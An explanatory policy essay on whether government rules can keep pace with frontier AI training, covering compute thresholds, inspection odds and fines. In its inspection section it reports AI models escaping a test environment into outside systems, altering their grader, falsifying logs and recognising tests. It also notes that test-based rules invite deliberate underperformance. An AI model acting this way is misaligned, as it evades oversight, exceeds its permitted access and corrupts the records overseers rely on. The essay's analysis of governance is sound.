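# Can government rules keep pace with how frontier AI developers train their models?

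## What is the argument that regulators cannot keep up?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training such a model involves many choices, known here as training practices, such as which data it learns from, which behaviour earns a high score, and what the people or programs that grade it are allowed to see. These practices affect what a model can do and how safely it behaves, so governments have begun to take an interest in them. The European Union and some American states now have laws that place duties on frontier developers.

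A common argument in AI policy is that government rules cannot control how frontier developers train their models. On this view, training methods change faster than officials can write rules or carry out inspections, so a binding rule (a legal duty whose breach an authority can punish) comes too late and nobody can enforce it. Good practice then spreads between companies only through persuasion, voluntary promises and industry standards. The argument is persuasive largely because of what developers do internally before they release a model.

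### From training to release

Developers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict this material over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but is not yet a useful assistant.

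Post-training is everything the developer does after that to shape the model's behaviour and skills. Sometimes the developer trains the model on more examples of a chosen kind, such as a large collection of radiological images. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, a grader scores it, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person who compares two answers or a program that checks whether a piece of code runs. Many models also learn at this stage to write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer or an action. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Bengio and colleagues find that capability gains come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier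 gains came largely from bigger models and more data. A developer can rework its post-training without repeating the expensive training run that came before.

Staff often use a new model before customers do, and their use can reveal problems that testing missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model for long-running tasks. The trial exposed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

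To release a model, the developer combines it with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, and either sells access or lets anyone download the model. Developers continue to fine-tune models after release based on what users report, so a product can change without new pre-training. An article in Lawfare discusses future models that would keep learning while people use them and might gain new capabilities that way.

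Governments have a limited view of how developers train their models. Large-scale pre-training needs data centres, which are hard to hide. But the policy writer Leicht points out in *A Moving Target*, a mid-2025 essay, that the same chips serve almost any purpose, and that nobody tracking public information about computing power could have foreseen the shift to models that reason at length. Officials can test a model after release, as any customer can, but between pre-training and release they depend mostly on what the developer tells them. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers know little about how companies build and safeguard most advanced models, least of all those used only internally, and that some of the secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

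Regulators sometimes get access to a model or a report of an accident, but neither shows them which behaviour the developer rewarded in last month's reinforcement learning. An American executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework through which developers share models with federal evaluators, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that OpenAI told the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, about the incident.

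### The instruments

Lawyers sort the available instruments into hard law, which an authority can enforce, and soft law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines soft law in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. A finer division would suit training practices better. The times in the table are rough, and individual cases vary a good deal.

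| Instrument | Who writes it | Time to write or change | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Usually years | Fines or other penalties laid down in the statute |
| Agency regulation | An agency, or the European Commission, under powers from a statute | Many months to several years | Penalties under the parent statute |
| Official guideline | The authority that applies the law | Weeks to months | Nothing for the departure itself, though the authority may find a breach of the underlying law |
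| Code of practice | In the EU's case, independent experts, with companies and others taking part | Around a year | The company has to show in some other way that it meets the statute |
| Industry standard | A standards body, through committees of companies and experts | Often years | Loss of a certificate or of customers, unless a law has adopted the standard |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, sometimes together with a government | Days to months | Criticism, and occasionally a case for deceiving the public |

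Voluntary standards are not always faster to produce than binding law. The IEEE, a large engineering society, launched its initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016, and Marchant gives the end of 2021 as the target for its fourteen standards. Some forms of binding law are quicker. European legislators can let the Commission amend parts of a law, such as a list of high-risk uses, without the full legislative procedure, and the change stands unless Parliament or the Council objects. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) recommended wide use of that power for the EU AI Act. The Act's first draft, from 2021, did not define general-purpose AI.

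A company may follow several sets of rules at once, and OpenAI (2026) keeps them in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. It relies on legal definitions, including compute thresholds (amounts of training computation above which a duty applies). The company's Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a developer's own account of how it tests for and responds to severe risks, and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

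The most prominent voluntary commitment is the White House Accord, or Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It centres on independent audits and internal controls, and its legal force is described as "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a promising path to self-regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight extends.

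### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The worry that law changes more slowly than the technology it governs is older than modern AI. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) called this lag the pacing problem in their book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, and they had nanotechnology, biotechnology and robotics in mind as much as computing. Andrew Askland's introduction to the book gives privacy as an example. Legislators draft privacy rules around particular technologies and practices, and when those change, the rules fit only a "snapshot" of something that no longer exists. The gap arises because technology speeds up while legislatures deadlock and agencies work through slow procedures, which leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under none.

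When Marchant applied this argument to AI in 2019, pace was only one of several obstacles to regulation. AI spans industries and agency jurisdictions, many of its risks fall under no existing regulator, its course is uncertain, and competing governments hesitate to restrict their own companies. Marchant expected no comprehensive regulation for some time unless a disaster occurred, and concluded that soft law would have to fill most of the gap. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer, 2022) goes further and treats the situation as settled. It argues that neither Congress nor the agencies it delegates to can keep up, and that soft law is the "new normal".

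David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* reproduces a shorter version of this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know about the harms, control has become "costly and slow".

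Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the car's design with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or polluted city air. By the time these effects were plain, too much depended on the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates this as a formal dilemma in which control based on early prediction fails because prediction is unreliable, and control that waits for the consequences fails because the technology has become hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political reason why technology becomes hard to change, which is that groups with an interest in its survival form around it.

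The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma would call for different solutions, though people often conflate them. A legislature that could pass a statute overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what to put in the statute. Bengio and colleagues describe the AI version as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed.

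Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little to undo, and keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. Croy doubts that the advice is usable as it stands, because correctability costs money and nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some ability to predict the harms, which Collingridge denied we have. Croy's answer is that prediction comes in degrees, and that our knowledge of most technologies falls somewhere between ignorance and hindsight.

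### The argument in premises

Applied to the training of frontier models, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Frontier developers change their training practices within months.
2. Legislatures and agencies take years to write or amend binding rules.
3. Inspections are too rare to catch the practices that matter.
4. A breach leaves little trace in the finished model.

Therefore authorities cannot enforce binding rules on training, and the adoption of good practice depends on persuasion, voluntary commitments and industry standards.

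To see how the premises work together, suppose a law forbade developers to score a model on its chain of thought during training, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide reasoning that looks bad. By the time the law took effect, developers might have switched to models that do much of their reasoning in some form other than readable text, and the rule would protect nothing. Even if the method had stayed the same, an inspector who came once a year would have to arrive during the right training run or find accurate records of it. Otherwise, the inspector would have to rely on the model itself, which would be poor evidence because it consists of a vast set of numbers and its answers might look much like those of a model whose developer obeyed the law.

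Some of the evidence for the speed of change comes from the companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI wrote most of its original Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and by August 2026 considered it obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. That month the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its research environments and monitoring, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes the announcement. OpenAI itself decided when to make these large changes to training.

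Marchant cites 2018 testimony to the House of Lords that overly specific legislation can be almost out of date by the time it is enacted. Pearl, in the Dickinson Law Review, lists technology outpacing legislation first among six barriers to regulating AI in the United States. According to TechSpective (2026), a law that looks sophisticated in 2026 may look obsolete by 2028.

The premise about speed is the old pacing problem. The premises about inspections and traces are specific to training, and each depends on the other. Rare inspections would hardly matter if officials could tell from testing a finished model how its developer had trained it, and the lack of traces would hardly matter if inspectors worked permanently inside the company. Testing has also become a less dependable substitute for inspection because models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to Bengio and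 colleagues.

The argument also concludes that soft law can work, because its drafters can revise it quickly and try several versions at once, and it can apply across borders. It can also gain some force indirectly. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), also by Marchant, gives the example of stem cell research, where the leading journals publish only scientists who follow the agreed standards. Insurers can refuse cover to companies that ignore a guideline, and courts can use a well-established principle to judge negligence. Marchant acknowledges that well-meaning companies comply while others do not, that the wording is often vague, and that about two-thirds of the 634 soft-law programmes for AI he and a colleague examined had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. AI companies may also have to follow guidelines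 that reduce their profits, a problem that scientists seeking publication do not face. Marchant still calls soft law a second-best solution that is often the only one available.

### The rival view

The main opposing view is that methods do change quickly, but a rule doesn't have to name a method. A law can instead apply to the company and its records. In the invented example, the law would drop the ban on scoring the chain of thought and require the developer to record what every training run rewarded, keep that record for a set number of years, hand it over on request, and not retaliate against any employee who reports that it is false. A missing or false record would be a breach whatever technique the company was using.

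Leicht calls measures of this type "paradigm-independent" and includes among them reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, safety and security protocols and outside evaluations. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI take a compatible view. They note that a rule often relies on a proxy, such as a compute threshold standing in for danger, and that careless drafting or a change in technology can break the link between the proxy and what it stands for. They call this "governance misspecification" and think better drafting can prevent or soften it. Others would speed up the regulator, and Verfassungsblog describes one such proposal, for an AI Office whose examiners stay in continuous contact with developers and can order interim measures in urgent cases.

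Supporters of binding rules also criticize reliance on voluntary commitments. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that a company that adopts a stricter standard than its rivals falls behind, so voluntary limits reward companies that ignore them. Fauchet wants a global agreement but concedes that any standard in it would need review within a year or two. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) accepts soft law as a beginning but warns that treating it as permanent leads to a decade of commitments with no enforceable accountability.

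Leicht supports the paradigm-independent measures but thinks they are limited. Transparency duties are better than nothing and help officials find out which methods are in use, but in his view no policy can avoid the technical details and still meet the particular demands of whatever advanced AI turns out to be. Even legal liability, which looks very general, seems to him to suit ordinary products better than systems that act on their own, where it is harder to say who was responsible.

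## How have new training methods overtaken rules already written?

EU lawmakers had to redesign the AI Act before they had finished it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. A company selling a system for a listed sensitive purpose, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend, would have had to manage its risks, meet standards for data quality and complete an assessment before putting it on the market. Systems outside the listed uses would have carried no duties. This scheme suited software built for one job, but a large language model can be used for many. The proposal had no category for general-purpose models, so any duties would have fallen mainly on whoever put the model to a listed use.

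ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and reached 100 million users in two months. In the last weeks of talks, in late 2023, negotiators from the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission still disagreed on whether to cover the most capable models, and companies were lobbying to keep them out, as Verfassungsblog recounted that December. The final Act covers general-purpose models and places heavier duties on those that pose "systemic risk". It entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

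In Leicht's account, the drafters first aimed at finished systems, and developers then moved to general-purpose models. The drafters added rules for those models, and developers moved again, to models that reason at length and that companies update in stages. Leicht says this shift made thresholds based on pre-training and duties tied to a release date "onerous and confusing". But the negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models before the law took effect, which shows that legislatures can respond to a change in technology while a bill is still open. They had little time to decide how officials would recognise a dangerous model, and they relied largely on a numerical threshold.

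### How a compute threshold works

In the EU, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Developers of such models have to test them for serious risks and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

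Computation seemed a sensible thing to measure in 2023, because for several years researchers had been able to predict roughly how well a model would perform from the amount of data and computation used in pre-training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that this reliance on scale also made regulation easier, because large training runs need so many scarce chips and so much energy that officials could identify the few companies attempting them.

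Developers can estimate the total in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model learns from. The 6 is a count of operations. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and then about twice that much work to calculate how each parameter should change. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of training data, this gives

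6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 1 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is the EU line. The example is realistic, since Caputo puts the training data of leading models in early 2025 at around 15 trillion tokens. The formula applies to "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, and for those P has to be the number in use.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The Commission's examples assume that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks. Whichever method a developer chooses, the Commission accepts an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent, so a company could in good faith report 9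 × 10^24 FLOP for a model slightly over the 10^25 threshold.

American policymakers set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. A developer would reach it by training a trillion-parameter model on the same 16.7 trillion tokens. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used this threshold for its reporting requirements until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California legislators used it in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and again in the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025.

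The American and European thresholds also have different legal effects. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a comparison of the earlier definitions, points out that in the EU a model below the threshold can still count as posing systemic risk. The Commission may designate such a model because of its abilities, training data or number of users. The Biden order's interim definition covered a general-purpose model if and only if it exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and California's current definition works the same way.

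### What goes into the total

A threshold that counted only pre-training would miss much of what developers now do to improve their models. The two laws in force count later training as well. California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, adds "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to the original training run. The EU's rules are more detailed because the Commission has published guidelines on them.

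| Computation spent on | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts, before and after release | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data (training material written by an AI model) | Counts if the data are not public, including samples the developer throws away | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger "parent" model that the new model learns from | Does not count | Not mentioned |
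| Training a separate model to grade answers | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users' questions | Outside the total, since it is not training | Outside the total, since it is not training |

The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a few named exceptions. The Commission chose this general rule over an exhaustive list because training methods vary so much and change so quickly. It thus accepted part of the pacing argument and wrote a rule that depends less on particular methods.

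### Where newer methods strain the line

The most awkward change for a compute threshold is inference scaling, which means letting a model use more computation when it answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, since the model is predicting but not learning. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example above would therefore need about 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it first wrote out 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it would need about 10^16, a hundred times as much, and might solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute would be the same in both cases. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from inference scaling in mathematics, software engineering and science.

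Caputo warned in early 2025 that the EU threshold might miss the real source of new capabilities unless officials interpreted the Act's phrase about "cumulative" training computation quite broadly. The Commission did interpret it broadly in its guidelines that July, which cover most of what a developer does to a model's parameters. But it would be hard to read "training" as including the computation used to answer a customer's question.

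How much this matters depends on whether pre-training is still important. Caputo thought it might be reaching its limits, partly because the world's supply of usable text is limited to perhaps 300 trillion tokens. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that larger pre-training runs were still improving models. Officials can therefore still infer something about what a model can do from the size of its training run, though less than they could in 2023.

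Heavier reinforcement learning causes a different problem because its computation, which counts in both jurisdictions, can come late. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and expect to stay below the EU threshold, then add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning some months later, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The developer has to track the total throughout the model's life. Officials may not know that the model needs their attention until the developer notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

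Training computation is also harder to calculate. In reinforcement learning, a model may make many attempts at a task and learn from only some of them, so the simple formula no longer gives the total. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data that are not public and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The same reasoning seems to cover discarded attempts in reinforcement learning, though the guidelines don't mention them by name.

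Other companies can also train a model further after they obtain it. Under the guidelines, such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation as went into the original model. A company that took a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and used 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning would fall just below that threshold. The Commission chose this share because it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, and it concedes that few modifications currently reach it. But a smaller amount of well-targeted training could still teach a model a dangerous skill.

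Efficiency gains make any fixed compute threshold less effective. If better methods let a developer get the same performance from a tenth of the computation, a model that would have needed 10^25 FLOP needs only 10^24, and its training total does not distinguish it from weaker models. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect because the EU total leaves out the computation used to train the large model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of models above the EU threshold, thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below it.

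One entry on that list shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a model is above the line. Inflection reported that it trained its Inflection-2.5 model with 40 per cent of the computation used for OpenAI's GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line. Epoch AI nevertheless listed the model at 10^25 because it assumed the model had used at least as much as a weaker predecessor, for which Inflection had published that figure. When companies disclose too little, Epoch AI often infers the computation from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long the model runs before answering.

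Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over several sites, does little to weaken rules based on total computation, because the total is the same wherever the chips are. A developer also could not avoid the EU threshold by training several models separately and merging them, because the guidelines add up the computation behind all the merged parts. Rules based on the size of a data centre are easier to avoid. The Biden order had a second trigger for data centres with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. Two linked sites with 60,000 chips each would both have been under that limit while together exceeding it. Distribution also makes a large run harder to detect, because each site may look ordinary.

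Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself as it is used, would create a further difficulty. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no developer had yet released a general-purpose model that could do this. If one did, there could be as many versions of the model as there are users. The amount of training measured at release would be a less useful guide to any of them, and a safety audit would describe a model that had since changed. Wilf-Townsend thinks this could make model-based regulation unworkable. Rules that apply to companies would also become less effective, because some of the important changes would happen while customers were using the model.

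Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent who uses a specialised AI tool every day and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against some clients. The original developer had taken effective precautions against this, and a software company had then adapted the model for insurers. The agent caused the change but knows the least about AI, and it is unclear which of the three should be liable.

The EU's guidelines would cover part of this case. They treat everything a developer does to a model after pre-training as part of the same lifecycle, so a developer that updated its model from customers' data would still have to assess and reduce risks. But a customer that changes its copy independently takes on a developer's duties only if it reaches a threshold of a third of the original training computation. An insurance office would never come near that threshold, however much its copy changed.

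### How fast the gap is growing

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates a trend in which the computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold each year. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and fines became possible in August 2026. If the trend held over those 32 months, the largest runs grew about sixtyfold while the EU's compute threshold stayed the same.

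A threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models therefore covers more and more ordinary ones. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have been. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, in April 2026, tens more models were about to cross the threshold within months.

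Models are also passing the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though a little later. The first that Epoch AI estimated to be above it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's central projection was about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528, depending mostly on how much companies invest and how many compete at the top. These figures leave out obscure models and count all versions built on one pre-training run as a single model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A regulator that had to assess each version separately would have more to do.

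All this concerns the amount of computation. It is harder to say whether training methods themselves are changing faster than before, because there is no agreed way to count changes of method. Wilf-Townsend notes that Cursor, which makes coding tools, was updating one of its models several times a day in late 2025. Capabilities have also risen quickly. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents in early 2026 could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. But that is a measure of results, and many small updates can produce large gains without any new method that would make a law ineffective.

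Training methods could start to change faster if AI systems took over more of the research. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues treated this as one of several possible paths to 2030, alongside a slowdown and steady progress. By 16 November, the EU's AI Office had included the automation of AI research in a briefing on technological developments for the Act's advisory forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The briefing suggests that officials take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how much faster research has become.

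If automation speeds up research, much of the work may involve models that the public never sees, though the law may still cover them. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models kept in-house can fall under the AI Act. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP, whether or not it releases the model.

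The gap between the EU's compute threshold and the largest training runs will keep growing until someone moves the threshold or the runs stop getting bigger. The evidence that training methods are changing faster is much weaker. Voluntary rules also become outdated, as OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework did over the same 32 months, but OpenAI could replace it at any time.

### Thresholds as a cheap first filter

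Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, but they value it because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is still time to prepare, and because it is a number that is fairly hard to manipulate. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that it is often considered more reliable than parameter count or dataset size, which have similar advantages. A threshold can then serve as a first filter that spares most developers further scrutiny and leaves officials with a shorter list to examine closely.

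The Commission already uses a threshold in this way for the more basic question of whether a model is general-purpose at all. It starts with the amount of training compute but decides based on what the model can do. A model that produces language, or turns text into images or video, probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. But a model that only transcribes speech would not qualify, even at 10^24 FLOP, because it can do only one kind of task.

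Other measures are closer to what lawmakers care about, but they are available later or are easier to game. Officials can test a model only once it exists, and can learn how many people depend on it only after its release. Leicht adds that a legal trigger based on test results would give developers a reason to make a model underperform deliberately. Company size is also a poor guide, because small firms can build very capable models and many large firms only experiment with AI.

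Several proposals therefore combine computation with other criteria. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. To catch newer models that needed less computation, it also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. After companies and others complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Because computation tends to get cheaper, this requirement would have exempted a growing number of models above 10^26 FLOP. Caputo would shift attention from size to greater transparency from developers and closer monitoring of data, new algorithms and the computation used for answering.

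The EU has mainly debated where to set the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk was put off. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change. Slow legislative procedure cannot explain the delay, because the Commission can amend the threshold without a new statute. The choice itself is difficult, because a higher threshold would exempt the many models that are no longer remarkable, but also more of the efficient models that reach the same capabilities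 with less training.

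## How often would a regulator have to inspect?

The third premise of the argument is that inspections are too rare to catch the training practices that matter. That depends on how long a practice lasts, how often inspectors come and what records they find. A simple mathematical model shows how these factors combine. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what any developer does.

### An illustrative model

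Suppose a developer follows a forbidden practice for T weeks and an inspector visits every I weeks. If the timing of the practice has nothing to do with the timing of the visits, the chance that a visit falls within it is

T / I, up to a maximum of 1.

If a developer spent six weeks of reinforcement learning breaking the hypothetical ban on scoring a model's chain of thought, a yearly inspection would have a 6/52 chance of falling in those weeks, or about 12 per cent. A quarterly inspection would have a 6/13 chance, or about 46 per cent. An inspector would have to come at least every six weeks to be sure of arriving during the violation.

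The developer may also know the inspection dates in advance. It could then schedule the six weeks between two quarterly visits and avoid inspection during that time. Unannounced visits would prevent this. If they came at random, four times a year on average, the chance of at least one falling within the six weeks would be about 37 per cent, whatever the developer planned.

A developer that repeats the breach risks being caught each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for the chance of being caught over repeated audits, which is 1 minus the chance of escaping them all. With one six-week breach and one visit each year, the chance that at least one visit in three years falls during a breach is 1 − (46/52)³, or about 31 per cent. Such a visit would often come too late to affect the models concerned.

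Records change the result much more. If the developer has to keep logs for R weeks, a visit can reach the practice while it is going on or at any time in the R weeks after it ends. The chance becomes

(T + R) / I, again up to 1.

With 46 weeks of logs, a yearly visit is certain to reach the six-week practice, because 6 + 46 = 52. Even 20 weeks of logs would give a yearly inspector a 50 per cent chance, slightly better than quarterly visits without logs. If developers kept logs for a full year, a yearly inspector could reach a practice that lasted a single afternoon. How quickly developers change their practices therefore hardly matters to a regulator with good records.

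### Recognising a breach

An inspector who reaches the evidence must also recognise the breach. If that happens with probability q, the chance of detection is q × (T + R) / I, with the fraction still capped at 1. More visits and longer logs raise the fraction but not q, so if q is one half, the chance of detection in this model never exceeds 50 per cent.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that q can be low even for insiders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), drawing on a brief by a UN scientific panel, recounts how the company's models escaped their test environment. OpenAI's own engineers, who had full access, saw some of the unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The models had also altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A retention rule is therefore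 worth little unless the logs are written by a separate system that the model cannot change.

Good records can still reveal incidents that everyone missed at the time. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into the live systems of real organisations. If each incident was in a single transcript, an inspector who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 3 per cent chance of coming across even one. Inspectors would need software to search the whole archive and would need to know what to search for.

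How much an inspector recognises also depends on the depth of the inspection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits by private firms into four levels of assurance, and much the same levels would apply to public inspections. The most basic audit takes a few weeks and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. It can expose dangerous capabilities and glaring gaps in a company's documents, but it relies largely on the company's own statements and would miss deliberate concealment. At the next level, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence, at a cost of $1 million or more. They can catch negligence and cherry-picked test results but still miss undisclosed training runs. Catching most concealment would take continuous access over several years, at several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues consider this very difficult at present, and they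 stress that all their cost figures are loose. On this account, inspectors today have a fair chance of recognising a careless breach but a poor chance if the developer has tried to hide it.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed records that would be harder to hide. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip would save a fingerprint of the model held in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of every large run to account for the fingerprints. Inspectors could then check a sample of chips months later, and a single chip from a forbidden run would be enough to expose the run. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide and have a 90 per cent chance of catching any forbidden run of around 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert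 nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

That estimate applies to very large runs. By Shavit's figures, detecting a run of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP would take roughly thirty times as many chip checks. Six weeks of reinforcement learning could use that little compute. Many chips already in use also lack the security features the scheme needs. An inspector would have to rely mainly on the developer's own records to check for changes in post-training.

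### When a fine deters

A company that considers only money will comply if the fine F multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what it gains from the breach. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is normally 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a firm with a turnover of €20 billion. The table gives the expected fine for the six-week practice.

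| Visits | Logs kept | Chance that a visit reaches the practice | Expected fine if the inspector always recognises the breach | Expected fine if the inspector recognises it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | None | 12% | €69 million | €35 million |
| Quarterly | None | 46% | €277 million | €138 million |
| Yearly | 20 weeks | 50% | €300 million | €150 million |
| Yearly | 46 weeks | 100% | €600 million | €300 million |

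With yearly visits and no logs, the expected fine is €69 million, a little more than one day's turnover for this firm. A practice that brought a successful model to market a few weeks sooner could easily be worth more than the fine.

The same arithmetic gives the required frequency of inspections. Suppose the practice is worth €200 million to the firm and the inspector recognises it half the time. Without logs, visits would have to come more often than every nine weeks to deter it. With 29 weeks of logs, one visit a year would be enough. If the inspector recognised the practice only a quarter of the time, the expected fine could never exceed €150 million, so even an inspector who worked permanently inside the company would not deter it.

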